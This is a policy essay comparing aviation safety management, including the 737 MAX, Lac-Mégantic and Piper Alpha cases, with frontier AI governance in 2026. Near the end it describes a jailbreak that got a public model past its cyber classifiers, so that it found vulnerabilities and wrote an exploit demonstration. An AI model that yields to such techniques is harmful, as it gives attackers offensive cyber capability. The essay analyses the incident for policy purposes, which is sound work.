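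The FAA invented this case to explain the benefits of its rule, and the case may exaggerate the difference an SMS makes. A manufacturer's quality system is supposed to catch faulty tools, and the older reporting rules might also have revealed the defect. Two trade associations similarly objected that Part 5 would largely duplicate repair stations' existing safety standards. The FAA answered that an SMS connects processes that companies would otherwise run separately. The example best supports this answer when the airline passes on a series of complaints that are each too minor to count as a failure.

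### Fatigue limits

The claim that safety management adds to the rules and never replaces them is hardest to defend for fatigue. Where a state allows it, an airline may replace the fixed limits on crews' working hours with a fatigue risk management system (FRMS), under which it sets different hours based on evidence of how tired its crews are. According to ICAO's manual, the airline may use an FRMS for all its flights, or for only some and keep the fixed limits for the rest.

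Part 117 of the US aviation regulations lets an airline exceed the fixed limits on flight and duty time if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) that is at least as safe as those limits.

Suppose the limit for two pilots is nine hours of flying, and an airline wants to open a route that takes nine and a half. It could add a third pilot, or it could propose an FRMS for that route, with a longer rest beforehand and a departure time that lets the crew sleep at night. To support the proposal, it might record how much the pilots sleep and test their reactions near the end of trial flights. The FAA would then judge whether these pilots are at least as alert as pilots who fly nine hours under the ordinary rule. If they are not, the airline has to keep to the nine-hour limit, even if its own managers consider the extra risk acceptable.

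On that route, management does replace a rule, because the crew may lawfully fly for longer than nine hours. But the fixed limit is still the standard for judging the FRMS, and it still applies to every flight without an approval. This closely resembles the FAA's equivalent-safety findings for aircraft designs.

Without a fixed limit, the FAA could not make this comparison. ICAO's general aim is that crews perform "at an adequate level of alertness", and the FAA would have to decide what was adequate. But the comparison carries over any mistake in the fixed rule. If nine hours is too long for a night flight, an FRMS could match that standard and still leave the pilots dangerously tired.

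A company cannot use its SMS to excuse itself from a rule, but a regulator can let a management system replace a particular rule if the company first shows that the result is as safe. Aviation's treatment of fatigue is a poor precedent for letting AI developers manage a risk that nobody has set a limit for yet.

### When performance-based rules suit a state

An FRMS is demanding for both the airline and the regulator, and ICAO warns states in its manual that performance-based rules, which allow this kind of flexibility, are "not always appropriate". A state should first consider how capable its industry is, including individual companies and the maturity of their SMSs. Having an SMS is "not an automatic assurance" that a company can meet a performance-based rule, because some of these rules are much harder to meet than others.

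One ICAO standard for navigation equipment is fairly easy to apply. It requires an aircraft to carry enough equipment to still navigate safely after any one item fails, but it does not list the items. The airline has to show that its aircraft meets this requirement. It can often do so with the manufacturer's data, which the authority can also consult. Authorities can also publish acceptable ways of complying, so that airlines do not have to devise their own.

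Judging whether a company is good at finding hazards is harder. ICAO suggests the authority look at the number, type and significance of the hazards the company has identified. This information is difficult to interpret, because a short list may come from a safe company or from one whose employees are afraid to report hazards. An inspector has to know the operation well to tell the difference.

ICAO therefore expects states that adopt this approach to need more staff and more expertise. Inspectors must learn to analyse safety data and judge how well a system performs, while keeping the skills to check ordinary compliance. ICAO also recommends training in negotiation and conflict resolution. It suggests involving enforcement agencies when a state drafts performance-based rules, because breaches of these are harder to prove than breaches of prescriptive rules. A state with a small aviation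 industry may be unable to pay for all this from fees alone.

The FAA will soon supervise far more SMSs. It required each of the 90 or so airlines to submit an implementation plan, which it then approved. There are about twenty times as many existing charter operators, and they will declare their own compliance. FAA inspectors will check their SMSs during routine surveillance. The inspectors will probably have less time for each SMS, but they can still check directly whether a charter company's pilots hold the right licences and whether its aircraft match their approved designs.

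## What happened when one layer was weak

If a management system depends on the rules and inspection around it, it should perform worse where those are weak. Accident investigations offer some evidence, because investigators often examine both the company and its regulator. But the sample is skewed, because accident inquiries don't cover weak regulators whose companies had no accidents. Investigations can explain how a layer failed in one case, but they provide little evidence of how often such layers fail.

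### How the FAA approved the 737 MAX

With its new engines, the 737 MAX might have failed the rules on handling at high speed, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall.

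MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle at which the wing met the air. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down in each case, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. The first two safety issues that the FAA (2021) listed in the original design were the reliance on a single sensor and the ability of MCAS to reset and repeat its command.

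The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine its approval of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), describes how an unsafe design passed through a mature approval process.

Part of the answer is the way Boeing classified the failure. It treated a mistaken activation of MCAS as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and met the 10⁻⁷ limit for that class by combining two probabilities. It put the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions at 10⁻³, which left much more room for the system itself to fail:

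10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The 10⁻³ figure came from FAA guidance on flight testing. The team thought it should help engineers choose which cases to test and should not be used in this calculation.

The classification also mattered because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a design with one sensor could pass as long as the sensor's failure was classified as no worse than hazardous.

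Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly to MCAS, assuming they would recognise a malfunction within one second and react within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which the pilot should have been able to overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The figures also came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer responses, even to events the pilots expected.

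The FAA was poorly placed to challenge these assumptions. Many of the documents it received were revised from the previous 737's, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. Boeing did not update some of the plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, and the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the system.

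The FAA had also delegated much of the work. It initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans and handed over more during the project. It first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people for five families of aircraft. Of those, 24 were engineers, some possibly at entry level. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who made findings for the FAA.

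The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is a judgment about what might have happened, but the team had good grounds for it. A reviewer who saw the whole system in one document could have asked why it relied on one sensor.

The demonstration required before approval was weak because the authority knew too little about what it was approving. The external standard also had gaps. The FAA followed its procedure for deciding which rules applied to a changed aircraft, but that procedure did not require anyone to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. Christopher Hart, who chaired the team, wrote that as systems become more complex, compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

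One of the team's remedies was a safety group inside the manufacturer that was independent of the designers and able to influence their work. The team suggested an SMS as one way to achieve this, a year before Congress ordered the FAA to require manufacturers to have one.

It is less clear whether an SMS would have prevented the crashes, because it would have added another internal process when Boeing had not followed one it already had. Boeing's instructions for safe design called for designers to consider removing a hazard, or protecting against it in the design, before relying on the pilot. The team found that MCAS did not comply with these instructions.

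The approval system could still correct itself after an accident, though it did so badly at first. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that again relied on the pilots, adding instructions for them on a runaway stabiliser. The aircraft kept flying for another four months, until the second crash. The FAA grounded it three days after that crash.

The team met in person for only four weeks, reviewed the certification but did not investigate the crashes, and did not require its members to agree on recommendations. It had no access to the contents of any briefings FAA staff may have received about MCAS, so the FAA may have known somewhat more than the documents suggest.

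### Boeing's SMS and the missing bolts

In 2020 the FAA accepted an SMS that Boeing's commercial aircraft business had adopted voluntarily. The acceptance meant the system met the intent of the FAA's Part 5 and ICAO's Annex 19. Congress had already ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture, and an expert panel began it in March 2023.

The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held more than 250 interviews and drew on seven surveys. According to its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, 2024), Boeing's procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not know what the SMS was for. Boeing had concentrated on safety risk management and, to some extent, safety policy. It had not fully implemented safety assurance and safety promotion.

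The gap was clearest in reporting. Boeing employees could report concerns anonymously through a system called Speak Up, but many distrusted the anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The managers did not consistently enter these concerns into the SMS, so it could lack any record of a hazard that an employee had reported. Managers could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command.

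Boeing often measured success by activity. For example, it counted how many employees had completed SMS training but did not measure what they could do afterwards. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of the annual incentive award in 2022. Staff had heard that the SMS should not disrupt older safety processes, so the two operated in parallel and nobody could easily tell which one governed a decision.

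Boeing closely fits ICAO's warning about companies that satisfy only the letter of the regulation. The FAA had compared Boeing's SMS with the frameworks and accepted it, but the panel found that documents written to comply with those frameworks left the average employee unsure of their role. The panel also doubted whether the FAA could effectively oversee manufacturers' SMSs.

Most of this evidence is qualitative. The panel did not compare Boeing with another manufacturer, so it could not say whether the confusion was unusual for a large company a few years into a new system. Still, in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

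On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a Boeing 737-9 operated by Alaska Airlines lost a door plug about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries.

Four bolts should have stopped the door plug from sliding upwards. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it in September 2023 to reach rivets that needed repair, and they closed it the next day without the bolts. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing's procedure required a removal record for this kind of work, and that record would have triggered an inspection after the plug was closed. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug. It then crept upwards a fraction of an inch on each flight, and a routine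 check before take-off would not have revealed the movement.

Boeing had known for at least ten years that its staff had trouble following the procedure for removing parts. It made corrections, which the FAA accepted, but the problems continued. The NTSB found that the FAA's audits and records were too poor to reveal the pattern. The NTSB also reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing's voluntary SMS was inadequate during the two years before the accident and lacked formal FAA oversight.

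The failure was in checking for defects, not in the design standard for the plug. The approved design required four bolts, so investigators did not need to debate how many would have been enough. This external standard made the defect easy to recognise once somebody looked, but finding it depended on Boeing's quality system, its SMS and the FAA's inspectors. All three missed a problem with a ten-year history.

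Boeing was still developing its SMS when it built the aircraft, so the accident is weak evidence against SMSs in general. It is better evidence that having an SMS on paper doesn't make a company safe. The NTSB recommended further development of the SMS, regular data on safety culture, and changes to FAA oversight.

### Canada's railways and airlines

Canada required SMSs of railways from 2001 and began to require them of large airlines in 2005, earlier than the United States. Its transport department, Transport Canada, presented them as an additional layer of safety. Critics, including the union for the department's pilot inspectors, argued that in practice the systems were replacing direct inspection. An inspector who once flew with a crew or examined an aircraft might now spend the day reading the airline's procedures.

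The dispute was partly about numbers, some of which came from two reports by the Auditor General of Canada. *Oversight of Civil Aviation* (2012) reported that Transport Canada had completed only about two-thirds of its planned inspections in a year. *Oversight of Rail Safety* (2013) reported that over three years the department had completed about a quarter of the SMS audits it had planned for federal railways. A regulator can defend moving from inspecting equipment to auditing management systems only if it carries out the audits.

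In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, a small town in Quebec, and killed 47 people. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, an engineer for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway had parked the train, with its 72 tank cars, on a slope for the night. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to maintain pressure in the train's air brakes. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. Air then leaked from the brakes, and the train rolled into the town.

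The rules required crews to set enough hand brakes to hold a train, and to test them. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the air brakes still on, so the test didn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. The board calculated that without air brakes the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, and perhaps as many as 26.

This was a performance-based rule, and it failed because the person applying it could not tell whether he had achieved the result. It was also the only barrier the law required. David Thomas notes in *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster* that regulations did not require any physical restraint that would have stopped the runaway train, such as chocks or a device to derail it. The baseline layer was therefore weak regardless of the railway's management.

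The railway wrote an SMS in 2002 but did not begin to implement it until 2010, and it was still not working properly in 2013. In Farmtario's *Railway audit inadequate before Lac-Megantic disaster, TSB says*, the board's chair, Wendy Tadros, also described poor training, a weak safety culture and too little spending on maintenance. A working SMS should have caught several of these problems and led the railway to examine its practice of leaving oil trains unattended on a slope, held in place by a locomotive in poor condition.

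Transport Canada's Quebec office first audited the SMS in 2010, eight years after the railway wrote it. The department knew about some of the railway's problems but did not always follow up on them. Fire Fighting in Canada's *Safety measures to blame for Lac-Megantic tragedy* (2014) reports that the board concluded the audits were not frequent or thorough enough.

Some critics thought the board had let the department off lightly. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Lac-Mégantic* points out that only three of the 18 findings on causes explicitly concerned regulatory failure. The count is a rough guide, because findings differ in importance and the board does not assign blame. The board's recommendations are more informative, and they covered both rules and management. In *TSB identifies systemic problems leading to Lac-Mégantic train accident* (2014), the Transportation Safety Board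 of Canada asked for physical defences against runaway trains and more thorough SMS audits.

This case cannot separate the effect of the missing chock rule from that of the railway's poor SMS. A law requiring chocks would probably have kept the train in place despite the poor SMS, and a working SMS might have led the railway to use chocks without a law. The accident does show how little protection an SMS gives when the company barely runs it and the regulator does little to check it. It does not show that SMS regulation generally fails on railways, because larger Canadian railways operated under the same regime without a disaster on this scale.

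The board reached a similar position in aviation. In May 2013 an air ambulance helicopter crashed soon after take-off from Moosonee, Ontario, killing all four people aboard. Transport Canada had not required this kind of operator to have an SMS. Its inspectors had found problems at the company before the crash, but Transport Canada gave the company time to fix them because the company seemed willing to cooperate. In its 2016 report, the board recommended that Transport Canada require all commercial operators to have an SMS, regularly assess whether each system works, and strengthen its oversight of operators that cannot manage safety effectively.

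### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry is the strongest case for the opposite view, because a duty to manage risk replaced much of the detailed law there. If that change improved safety, perhaps management systems can work without most technical rules.

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this. When another pump stopped, they started the one without its valve, and the gas condensate that leaked out exploded. Pipelines from other platforms fed the fire, and 167 people died.

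Piper Alpha was subject to detailed regulations on matters such as construction and fire-fighting equipment, and an approved body had to certify that each installation was fit for use. Lord Cullen's *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) found that the operator's system for handing over maintenance work had broken down. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the disaster and missed this. Cullen thought the existing regulatory approach encouraged companies to comply with detailed requirements without asking what could destroy a platform.

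He proposed that every operator write a safety case to show that it had controlled the major hazards of its installation. Britain adopted this in 1992 and replaced much of the older law over the next four years:

| | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production | Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no role in production |
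| Technical requirements | Many detailed regulations | Mostly goals, with guidance and industry standards on how to meet them |
| Major hazards | No overall assessment for the regulator to accept | A safety case, which the HSE must accept before the installation operates |
| Safety management | Inspectors concentrated on equipment | The safety case must show that the management system is adequate |
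| Outside check on equipment | A certificate of fitness from an approved body | Independent specialists verify the equipment on which safety depends |

The operator gained a lot of freedom. Regulations had once specified fire-fighting equipment, for instance, but the operator could now study the fires that might occur on its own platform and choose protection to match, so two platforms could reasonably have different systems. In that sense, goals replaced prescriptive rules, and the reform is a counterexample to the claim that management works only on top of detailed technical law.

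The reform is a poor example of management on its own, however, because it also made operators show more in advance. They could not run an installation until the HSE had accepted its safety case. Rules from 1996 also required operators to list the parts whose failure could cause or worsen a major accident, and to have independent, competent people examine them. If a company relied on a fire pump, for example, someone outside the line of management had to confirm that the pump suited its purpose and still worked.

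The operator could propose its own means of control, but its argument had to meet tests that others had set for how much risk was acceptable. British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also suggested that a worker's risk of death from the job should not normally exceed one in 1,000 a year.

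Engineering codes also survived, though mostly outside the regulations. They became less binding in law but remained as important in deciding what is reasonably practicable, because the HSE normally starts from established good practice. An operator can argue for using thinner steel in a pressure vessel than the accepted standard recommends, but it has to show that the result is as safe, and the HSE's specialists can compare the proposal with a standard based on decades of experience.

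The offshore case therefore supports replacing many prescriptive rules with goals, provided that the company must persuade a regulator to accept its argument and that engineers already know a good deal about the hazards. It offers less support for a management duty in a field that has no established good practice for the regulator to use.

Even with these supports, safety cases did not guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations under *Key Programme 3*. All of them needed an accepted safety case, yet the HSE found wide variation in the condition of equipment and the testing of safety systems. Acceptance could establish that the safety case's argument was sound when the HSE read it, but inspectors still had to visit the platform to check whether the valves worked.

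It is also hard to say how much of any later improvement came from the safety case. Britain changed its regulator, legal requirements and inspection methods within a few years, and the disaster itself had made operators more cautious. No similar group of platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison.

### Measuring the effect of an SMS

Matthew Thomas reviewed the evidence on SMSs for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012). He searched across transport and other high-risk industries and found fewer than 40 directly relevant studies. Companies with an SMS tended to do better, but many studies measured employees' behaviour or opinions of safety, and relatively few measured accidents. The studies also disagreed about which parts of an SMS mattered most, though management commitment and good communication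 appeared fairly often.

Comparing companies with and without an SMS can overstate its effect, because well-run companies are more likely to adopt one early and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. Opinion surveys can also overstate it, because employees who have just completed SMS training may report a better safety culture before anything has changed in their work.

The FAA faced the same shortage of evidence when it extended the SMS requirement in 2024. It estimated the cost at $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards companies found, but did not quantify the benefits. Companies in its voluntary programme had reported improvements, though the FAA called these reports anecdotal. One company said that management now acted on high-risk problems within hours and on low-risk ones in less than 90 days. Another reported a substantial drop in the main categories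 of risk it tracked. Both results are encouraging, but neither measures how many accidents occurred.

The FAA also reviewed accidents from 2015 to 2019. Charter operators had 215, with 121 deaths, and air tour operators had 33, with 16 deaths. The FAA judged that an SMS could have mitigated 39 of these accidents, or about 16%, that caused death or serious injury (35 charter and four air tour). It thought an SMS might also have prevented some of the less serious accidents.

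This figure does not estimate how many accidents the rule will prevent. The FAA knew how each accident had happened, which made it much easier to see what hazards the company should have identified. "Could have mitigated" is also true only if the SMS works. Boeing and the Canadian railway both had SMSs but missed hazards that investigators later considered obvious.

Accident rates are unlikely to settle the matter soon for small operators. Assume there were about 1,850 charter operators throughout those five years, close to the recent count. The 215 accidents then come to:

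215 ÷ 5 ÷ 1,850 ≈ 0.023 accidents per operator per year

At that rate, the 45 charter operators in the FAA's voluntary programme in 2023 would expect about five accidents in five years, or a little over four if an SMS prevented 16% of them. A difference of one accident could easily be chance, and the calculation doesn't account for the likelihood that operators that volunteer are safer or larger than average. A bigger effect would be easier to detect, but researchers would still need many more operators or years.

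The good safety record of American airlines also does not show how an SMS would perform without the baseline layer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted in 2019 that these airlines had had only one passenger death in more than ten years. But all of them had the full baseline layer throughout that period, and many were still developing their SMSs for much of it.

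## What frontier AI safety frameworks rest on today

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, and found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. By December 2026, the European Union and California had made parts of it compulsory, and a US government order had led one developer to withdraw two models. The frameworks therefore have some law beneath them, but most of the new law adds duties to manage risk and provides little of what design approval, licences and operating rules provide in aviation.

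### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

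The figure of 10²⁵ determines who has the duties and is not a technical limit. A developer may lawfully train a model with a hundred times as much computing, whereas an aircraft maker may not exceed the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can carry out their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that does not sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

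Under the code's safety and security chapter, every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks specific to its model. It must define in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and go ahead only if the model stays within that level.

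Suppose a developer decides not to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer chooses that limit, the test, and how far below the limit the result must fall. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, around the time of release, but does not have to wait for the office to agree.

The Commission can afterwards demand documents, run its own tests on the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It could therefore decide that a developer's limit was too loose, which gives Europe the beginnings of an external standard. But no figure or pass mark has been published, so a developer cannot look up beforehand what limit would be tight enough.

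### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model at release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

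The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This resembles the severity classes in the FAA's table, but the table also sets permitted probabilities, whereas the law lets the developer decide how likely such an incident may be.

California thus requires a developer to keep its own promises. If a developer commits in its framework to testing whether every model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the developer decides the test is too strict, it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An airline can also relax its own procedures, but only down to the minimum set by the operating rules.

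SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so the law could accommodate an external standard if someone wrote one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state.

### The executive order and the White House Accord

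On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the government helps choose those partners.

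All of this is voluntary. The White House order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it might never apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The NSA director's decision establishes only that a model is powerful enough to deserve attention, and is not a finding of compliance. The order does not require anyone to then decide whether the model is safe to release.

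Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside check. She also points out that the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The FAA also writes and applies its own standards, which weakens the first objection. But it publishes them, so anyone who suspects a mistake, including a foreign regulator or an accident investigator, can compare the design with the text. Outsiders can't make that comparison when the threshold is secret. Secrecy may be justified, since a published cyber test could show attackers what to try, but it makes independent reviewers with security clearance more important.

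In September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is also voluntary. Those terms concern how a company organises its controls rather than how much risk a model is allowed to pose.

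| Instrument | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, though the Commission can challenge its choice | The AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, if a violation comes to light |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | State authorities |
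| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; the NSA director sets a threshold of capability | Government testers, if the developer gives them access |
| White House Accord | The company | An external auditor |

### Management standards and technical standards

Companies often cite ISO/IEC 42001 as the international standard for AI. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in 2023, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

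ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a safety framework that rests on it is one management system resting on another. An organisation that follows the standard must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. These requirements are similar to the elements of an airline's SMS. The organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks whether it has chosen some and applies them. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if only one of them released models that could write working cyberattacks.

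The American standards agency, NIST, similarly lets organisations decide how much risk is tolerable in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) and the 2024 supplement on generative AI. Its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models deals more directly with the dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover. There, NIST asks developers to define for themselves which levels of misuse risk are unacceptable.

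In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act. The request covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties for general-purpose models. The Act also provides for standards on those duties. If the Commission adopts one, a developer that follows it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until then, developers can rely on the code of practice.

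All these documents can still be useful, because a developer that has never thought about who may delay a release will benefit from having to name someone. But aviation also has technical standards, such as DO-178C for software. An AI standard of that type might specify how many hours skilled testers must spend trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and which findings would require the developer to fix the safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework contain no such requirement.

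### Aviation's elements and their AI counterparts

Comparing the seven main elements of aviation's baseline layer with these laws and standards, as they stood in December 2026, gives the following result:

| Aviation element | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| External technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's guidance | They set out a process and no limit on risk |
| Certification basis | The four risks in the EU code, plus any others specific to the model | The developer decides what is acceptable for each risk |
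| Agreed means of compliance | The EU code as a whole | Following it shows that the developer manages risk, without showing a particular level of safety |
| Finding by an authority before use | Voluntary federal testing, and designation by the NSA director | Designation concerns capability, and no authority has to accept the model |
| Licensed operator | None in the EU Act, SB 53 or the federal order; New York has a duty to register | Registering does not require a developer to prove its competence |
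| Operating limits | EU bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring | The bans do not depend on what a particular model can do |
| Mandatory correction in service | The Commission's power to order a withdrawal; US export controls | The authority has no published technical standard for when to act |

Several rows of the table describe legal duties. The EU code gives developers a common list of risks, which they lacked when each wrote its own framework from scratch. The largest gap is in the middle of the table, where an aviation authority would compare the evidence for a particular product with a standard and accept or reject it.

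Governments already have more power over mandatory correction than over any other element. The US government used such a power in June 2026, under a law Congress had not written for AI safety.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than almost any human expert. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to involve a cyberattack.

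Within days, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting round such safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

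On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

#### The government's reasons

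The letter contained no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials gave their reasons mostly in public remarks. The government said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's guardrails that gave it Mythos-level capabilities, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (2026).

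*Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes a fuller version from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. He argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the public has access to Mythos. Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was dangerous and should be regulated, and in his view it had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small". He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks also wrote that the administration wanted Fable back in general release as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

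Relations between the two sides were already bad. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Anthropic had sued. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his criticism of the process does not depend on it.

#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked only one specific behaviour. It calls a jailbreak universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had found one of those for Fable 5. Anthropic had said at the launch that probably no model could be made completely resistant to jailbreaks. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough for recalling a model, almost no developer could release a model.

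It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's technique got some of these requests through, but nothing dangerous. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which programmers do every day.

To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

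Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this capability from attackers, who could have used another model.

The argument resembles the FAA's reasoning when it accepts an unusual design because the design is as safe as those already approved. But no authority had found the older AI models acceptable, and their presence on the market was little evidence that their risks were tolerable. Each model in a series could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass this comparison.

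#### How the restriction ended

The government eased the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but the letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 was more capable and had fewer safeguards, but it returned first because the government could approve its users. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

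In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were strong, it is unclear what standard Fable 5 had failed to meet.

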